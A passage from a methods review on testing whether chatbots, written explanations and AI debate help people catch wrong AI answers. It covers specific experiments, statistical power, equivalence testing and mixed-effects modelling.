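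The pilot study by Kruschel and colleagues gave its two groups more equal information. The researchers based the written questions and answers on what people had asked in earlier tests and on the topics the chatbot was meant to cover. The 42 participants first made 16 practice forecasts of bike rentals, with the model's forecast, its graphs, feedback, and help from either the chatbot or the written answers. They then made new forecasts without feedback or help, so the results measure what they had learned, not how well a chatbot supports people while they decide.

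| | Chatbot | Written questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where the model fails | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Participants did significantly better than the deliberately weakened model, but none of the differences between the chatbot and the written help was significant. Since every participant had some kind of help, the pilot can't show whether either kind was useful. People may have beaten the model through common sense about cycling, or because feedback in the practice round had shown them where it went wrong.

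*Kruschel and colleagues* write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but the data do not justify that much confidence. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported test runs from a forecasting error about 10 rentals lower with the chatbot to one about 15 higher. A benefit of 10 rentals would be nearly half of the 21 by which participants beat the model. Participants also made only modest use of the help, so the pilot provides little evidence about what a chatbot does for people who question it at length.

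### How an exchange can lower scrutiny

Taking part in a conversation may make people less careful, regardless of what they learn from it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in an experiment where the assistant asked the questions. The 180 participants, from Prolific, used it for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the others a recommendation straight away.

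Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, one had a lock arriving in two weeks when the instructions required installation within one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Good recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

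After answering questions, people spent less time on the recommendations and accepted more of both kinds, by similar amounts. They were also more satisfied with the assistant. Many static explanations have the same effect on acceptance.

The assistant used people's replies to tailor its recommendations, which gave them a good reason to ask for fewer changes. But tailoring was not a good reason to accept a recommendation that broke a stated requirement. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in another part. They may have assumed that the assistant had taken care of anything it had asked about.

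The assistant gave no explanations, so the result may not carry over to people who ask about a model's reasons. People who ask questions may be more alert than people who answer them. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers should not treat conversation as a sign of careful checking. They should measure how closely people examine the answer after a chat, as well as how much they chat.

### Two sides that answer each other

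In a debate, two opponents can question each other so that the participant, usually called the judge, doesn't have to. In the single-turn experiment with science fiction stories, the writers could not reply to each other, and judges did no better with the arguments and quotations than with the quotations alone.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a second turn, in which ten professional writers replied to each of the earlier arguments with quotations from the story. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers who had done a trial version. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the replies. For comparison, they also answered questions for which they saw the quotations but no arguments.

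Judges could decline to answer. The bonus rules at first made declining worthwhile when judges were less than 60% sure, and later when they were less than 75% sure. The table shows their second judgements. The remaining percentages are questions they declined.

| Worth declining when | Quotations only | Quotations, arguments and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60% sure | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |
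| Less than 75% sure | 66.7% right, 13.7% wrong | 64.7% right, 13.3% wrong |

Arguments and replies did not significantly affect how often judges were right. Under the first rule, judges given arguments were wrong slightly more often, and confidently wrong more often, but this could be chance. With only 16 judges, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

The replies may have added little that was new. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some humans. The wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The first argument for the right answer had already included the point that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the reply to the opposing argument repeated it.

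Later experiments with questions from the same collection of stories had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues showed judges only what human debaters wrote and the short passages the debaters quoted, not the full story. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a discussion with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise.

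In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges, who again could not read the story, were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues replaced the stories with disputed claims on topics such as COVID-19, about which judges already had opinions. Judges were again more accurate after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after talking to one.

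Several design differences could explain why the results differ from those of the two-turn study. The most obvious is access to the story. Judges in the two-turn study could search it for five minutes and had been selected for being good at this, so they may have found the important passage themselves. Judges who cannot open the story learn about it only from the debaters, so a debate can help them more.

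The comparison conditions also differ. Parrish and colleagues compared a debate with the quotations alone, so any benefit would have come from the arguments. Khan and colleagues compared judges who saw a debate with people who had no help, so the 28-point gain includes whatever judges learned from the quotations. Michael and colleagues compared a debate with an unopposed adviser who was wrong half the time. Their 10-point gain is good evidence that an opponent helps when the alternative is one unreliable adviser, but it doesn't show that a debate is better than a neutral set of quotations.

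The exchanges also differed. In the two-turn study, each writer replied once to a text that someone else had written weeks or months before any judge saw it, and could not respond to a judge's doubts. The debaters in the 2023 experiment could answer each other over several rounds, and judges could ask for more. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A researcher could find out by showing new judges the quotations from successful debates without the arguments. If those judges did equally well, the benefit would come from the debaters' choice of evidence.

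### Making the comparison fair

Researchers can equalize time by having the static group read for as long as the average conversation lasts, as in the experiments with a 15-minute reading group. However, a fixed period can keep people on a page they have finished reading. It also hides the drawback of taking longer, since people may not want to spend 12 minutes on something they could do in seven. It is better to run one comparison with equal time and another in which people stop when they like, and to report the time taken in both.

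Giving both groups equal information is harder, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask. A researcher can collect questions in a pilot study and give the static group written answers to the common ones, as Kruschel and colleagues did. A stricter method is to pair each person who has a conversation with someone who only reads the transcript. Both see the same questions and answers, but only one chose the questions. If the two groups do equally well, the gain came from the information. If the group that had conversations does better, being able to ask about their own doubts probably helped, although taking part may also have kept them more attentive.

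Experiments on interactive explanations also need to control for extra features. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays a reasoning trace as an interactive diagram and automatically flags steps that may be wrong. The 16 people interviewed found it helpful compared with plain text. To test whether the interaction helps people find errors, a researcher would have to give the comparison group the same flags in a fixed text, because the flags alone could produce the benefit.

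Researchers can use logs of each conversation to check whether people asked about the answer they were judging or about machine learning in general, whether the replies were true, and whether an expert or chatbot gave away the right response. Someone who doesn't know which participants judged well should classify the questions, since it is easy to read insight into the questions of people known to have succeeded.

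Researchers can also use the logs to identify participants who never used the interaction, but leaving them out is misleading because people who ask questions may be more careful to begin with. Suppose each group of 100 contains 40 keen people, who judge 75% of answers correctly, and 60 others, who judge 60% correctly. If the chatbot has no effect, both groups will average 66%. If only the keen people use it, its users will still score 75%, 9 points above the static group.

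The main analysis should therefore compare everyone who was offered the interaction with everyone who was not, and report non-users separately. If the offer doesn't affect non-users, the researcher can estimate the average effect on users by dividing the overall difference by the share of people offered the interaction who used it. For example, if 40% of those offered a chatbot used it and the overall gain was 2 points, users gained an average of 5 points. The estimate would be wrong if people who ignored the chatbot still trusted the model more because they could have questioned it.

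## Sample size, analysis and how far the results carry

Many of these experiments compare groups of about 50 people, the number that Kim and colleagues recruited for each HIVE study. Suppose a researcher compares the average scores of two such groups, and individual scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference, which is how much it would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with new people, is 25 × √(2 ÷ 50) = 5 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. The same arithmetic gives the number of people needed for any difference:

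people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ true difference)²

Finding a 5-point difference takes about 390 people per group. The chance of finding a difference that really exists is called *statistical power*.

| People per group | Difference found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a true 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 11% |
| 50 | 14 points | 17% |
| 100 | 10 points | 29% |
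| 200 | 7 points | 52% |
| 390 | 5 points | 80% |

If ten teams each tested an explanation whose true effect is 5 points, with 50 people per group, about eight of them would report no significant effect. The others would overestimate the benefit, because a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant in a sample of that size. So "no significant effect" in a small experiment does little more than rule out a very large effect. The confidence interval is more informative. If the observed difference is 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +12, which includes both real harm and a worthwhile benefit.

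Much of the spread in people's scores arises because each person judges only a few answers. If someone catches half of all errors in the long run but sees only four, their score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 16 errors, this falls to 12.5 points. Researchers can therefore gain statistical power by showing each person more wrong answers, as well as by recruiting more people.

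In the used-car experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants each judged 16 cars. As a result, the standard deviation of their overall scores was only 11.5 points, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 3.7 points in overall accuracy. But each person got wrong advice on only four cars, so the experiment leaves open whether explanations affected people's ability to catch errors. The printed odds ratios are compatible with explanations making people overrule wrong advice anywhere from about 8 points less often to 4 points more often.

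### Supporting a claim of no effect

To claim that an explanation makes no difference, a researcher can use an *equivalence test*. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, for example 5 points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. If it does, the data rule out both a benefit and a harm of 5 points or more.

An experiment can support the claim that explanations make no meaningful difference if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups lies entirely within a chosen margin, such as 5 points either way. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the interval extends 8.2 points on either side of the observed difference, so the experiment would fail this test even if both groups had the same average. About 430 people per group would give an 80% chance of passing when the true effect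 is zero. A 15-point margin would be much easier to meet, but few people would call a 14-point improvement negligible, so researchers need to justify the margin before they see the results.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The first might be that the explanation has no effect, and the second that its effect is probably within 10 points of zero in either direction (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10). If two groups of 50 had identical averages, the data would be 2.2 times as likely under the first hypothesis, which is weak evidence of no effect. With 390 people per group, the data would be 5.7 times as likely.

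How strongly a result favours no effect depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative allows for much larger effects, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same result from 50 people per group favours no effect by a factor of 6. The factor changes because the alternative now spreads probability over effects that nobody expected. Researchers should therefore report the factor for several reasonable alternatives.

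*Quality Without Usefulness* shows that a null result can fall far short of evidence for no effect. The researchers treated odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect, which is about 5 percentage points either way when 40% of judgements are correct. To accept equivalence, they required at least 95% of the estimated probability to fall in that range, but only 35% did in their main comparison with a bare prediction.

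### Items are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about bird photos or exam questions in general, but they test only a sample of items, each consisting of a question and the model's answer and explanation. Suppose the effect of an explanation varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a researcher picks ten photos, the choice of photos alone gives the average effect a standard error of 20 ÷ √10 ≈ 6.3 points. Recruiting 10,000 people would not reduce this error, because they would all see the same ten photos. A benefit found with those photos might not appear with another ten.

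The used-car data show how much it can matter whether judgements of the same car are treated as independent. When GPT-5.1's overall advice was wrong, people overruled it 46.5% of the time if its separate assessments of the photos and specifications disagreed, and 31.2% if they agreed. Each figure comes from about 480 judgements. If every judgement counted as independent evidence, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly once in a million experiments. But each group contained only eight cars, and when the researchers compared the averages for the cars, the p-value was 0.086, which is not significant.

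For the same number of judgements, many items that each get a few judgements are usually better than a few items that everyone sees. The researchers in that experiment gave each person 16 cars from a pool of 64. Items also have to come from the range of cases the conclusion is about, since 64 cars from one German website cannot represent every kind of purchase.

### Modelling people and items together

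A *mixed-effects model* takes both sources of variation into account. For an experiment in which people accept or reject answers, it can look like this:

log-odds of accepting = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + b₂ × correct + b₃ × (explanation × correct) + person + item

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share accepted divided by the share rejected. "Explanation" is 1 if the participant saw an explanation, and "correct" is 1 if the model's answer was right; otherwise each is 0. The person term allows for some people accepting more answers than others, and the item term for some answers looking more plausible.

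With this coding, b₁ is the effect of the explanation on accepting wrong answers, and b₁ + b₃ is its effect on accepting right ones. The interaction, b₃, matters most because if it is zero, the explanation changed how readily people accept answers but not how well they tell right ones from wrong ones.

In the used-car experiment, explanations increased the log-odds of accepting right advice by 0.23 (from 69.9% to 74.6%) and of accepting wrong advice by 0.10 (from 60.0% to 62.3%). The interaction, which is the difference between these increases, is about 0.14 (the paper gives both 0.138 and 0.143), with a standard error of 0.165 and a p-value of about 0.4. This is the direct test of whether explanations improved people's judgement, and it does not support that claim, even though the increase for right advice was significant when tested separately and the increase for wrong advice was not.

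It also doesn't show that explanations had no such effect. By the same calculation as before, the experiment would find an interaction 80% of the time only if it were about 0.46 or larger. An interaction of that size would occur, for example, if acceptance of right advice rose from 70% to 79% while acceptance of wrong advice stayed the same. Interactions generally take more data to detect than average effects of the same size, and they take about four times as many people when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers with similar noise in both.

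The researchers also fitted a model of whether people's decisions were correct. It estimated almost no variation between participants, but a standard deviation of 0.93 in log-odds between cars. If people judge a typical car correctly 64% of the time, they would be correct 41% of the time for a car one standard deviation harder and 82% for a car one standard deviation easier. Part of the variation between cars reflects whether the advice for each car was right. Even so, a different selection of cars could have changed the results far more than a different selection of similar participants.

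That model let cars differ in difficulty but assumed that explanations had the same effect on every car. To generalise to new items, a researcher should also let the effect of the explanation vary between items, provided there are enough items to estimate this variation. Leaving it out may make an effect that comes from a few items look more certain than it is.

### Planning the tests in advance

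Preregistration can fix the hypotheses, sample size, analysis and exclusion rules in advance. It lets readers see which tests the researcher planned and which were added after seeing the results. Unplanned tests are still useful, but mainly as a source of ideas for the next experiment.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect and a researcher tests five independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. A common correction is *Holm's method*, in which the researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

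*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested four preregistered hypotheses. The only significant result was that explanations increased correct decisions (p = 0.025, one-sided test). Holm's method, which corrects for testing several hypotheses, would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. Researchers disagree about whether separate hypotheses need a joint correction, but a result that is significant only without one needs to be replicated.

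### From lay people to professionals

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave the same task to 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. Participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student and decided whether the praise was effective. Effective praise mainly meant crediting the student's effort instead of their ability. Everyone had the same short training. They judged 20 messages in each of five conditions, four of which included a verdict from GPT-4, an older model. The verdicts were right 80% of the time.

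| What people saw | Wrong verdicts accepted (tutors / lay) | Right verdicts rejected (tutors / lay) | Judgements correct (tutors / lay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 69.6% / 71.4% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 70.3% / 74.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 72.6% / 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 70.7% / 76.2% |
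| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 72.9% / 76.8% |

Lay people followed the AI more often than tutors did, which made them more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. Tutors were more sceptical but hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. When shown only the verdict, tutors accepted right verdicts 13 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for lay people. When they also saw written reasons, the gap was about 9 points in both groups. Across the groups, written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts, as many experiments with lay people have also found.

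The tutors may not have been experts at this particular task, since without the AI they did no better than lay people. They were also younger, averaging 22 compared with 39, so age could explain some of the difference in scepticism. Chen and colleagues did not report a test of whether explanations affected the two groups differently. The groups differed significantly with highlights but not with written reasons, which doesn't show that the size of the difference depended on the type of explanation.

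Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report a sharper contrast between lay people and physicians. They had 623 lay people distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians name skin diseases from photos. Wrong AI advice made the lay people much less accurate, especially when GPT-4V explained it, but barely changed the physicians' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

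Two problems weaken this conclusion. The groups did different tasks, which Xu and colleagues say are not directly comparable. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much, however readily they followed it.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. But each person saw only two or three such cases, so someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would count as deferential about three times in four. The comparison suggests experience helps, but the measure cannot show whether people followed the AI or just found the cases hard. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about a version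 of the study that later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, says the effect of explanations fades sharply but not completely with clinical training.

Other studies of clinicians give mixed results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites Gaube and colleagues, who found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that nearly all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

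We can therefore reasonably expect professionals to face the same risk of accepting wrong answers, but the size of the effect may differ. Someone who can solve the problem alone can compare the explanation with their own solution, but may also be too confident to read it.

### Other interfaces and newer models

The melanoma experiment also shows how much results can depend on what people see. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photos each person saw. The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the AI's help.

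| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| GradCAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heatmaps made little difference, so a researcher who tested only them would have concluded the same about explanations in general. Written explanations helped more than the bare prediction when the AI was right and did significantly more harm when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, then based on these figures, written explanations would give better overall accuracy than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

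The experiment tested only one prompt and one layout, so its results may not apply to written explanations in general. GPT-4V wrote each explanation in a single attempt, which Xu and colleagues say may have encouraged a confident tone. Format can also affect performance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites Prinster and colleagues, who found that radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the case than with ones based on typical examples. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, which is unsurprising given the many combinations of task and interface.

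Results are harder to apply to newer models, because the errors change as well as the explanations. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and people catch 70% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. A newer model makes only 30 errors on the same questions, 5 obvious and 25 subtle. People now catch only 8 or 9 errors, or 28%, although they are just as good at spotting each kind. They are still better off, because they accept 21 or 22 errors instead of 50. The old experiment would therefore greatly overestimate the share of the new model's errors that people catch, and would also overestimate the number they accept.

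These numbers are invented, and newer models may not improve in this way on every task. To find out, researchers can run a current model on many questions, collect its real mistakes and show participants enough of them to measure how often people catch them. This doesn't reproduce the experience of using a model whose errors are rare, but unlike inserting artificial mistakes or simulating a weaker model, it tests people on the kind of mistakes a current model makes.

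### Language models as participants

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgements, including those comparing matching and mismatched explanations, so none of its results are findings about people.

The number of judgements is also misleading, because the two models that wrote the explanations also made the judgements, which covered 60 weekly forecasts of one household's electricity use. More judgements from these models would give a more precise estimate of their behaviour, but would not show how much people differ or how a typical person responds.

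The paper cites Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that language models standing in for people reproduced human conclusions about broad qualities of explanations but were less reliable when the task required checking numbers or deep subject knowledge. Judging whether an answer is right often requires both. Hong and Roth's comparison also gives reason for caution, since explanations helped their model predictors far more than their human volunteers.

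The errors could also go in the other direction. In one test in *Quality Without Usefulness*, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The model judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a written explanation and 15% with one. The researchers think fluent text may reassure people even more easily than it does the models, which is plausible but untested. But people might also notice that a forecast of low electricity use in January makes no sense.

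Model judges can help researchers prepare an experiment with people by revealing ambiguous instructions, showing whether an explanation gives away the answer, and suggesting which of many designs to test properly. Before relying on them for more, a researcher should have people and models judge the same items with and without explanations, and check whether the interaction between explanation and correctness is similar for both. Agreement on average ratings is not enough, because a model can match people's averages and still respond differently to the explanation.
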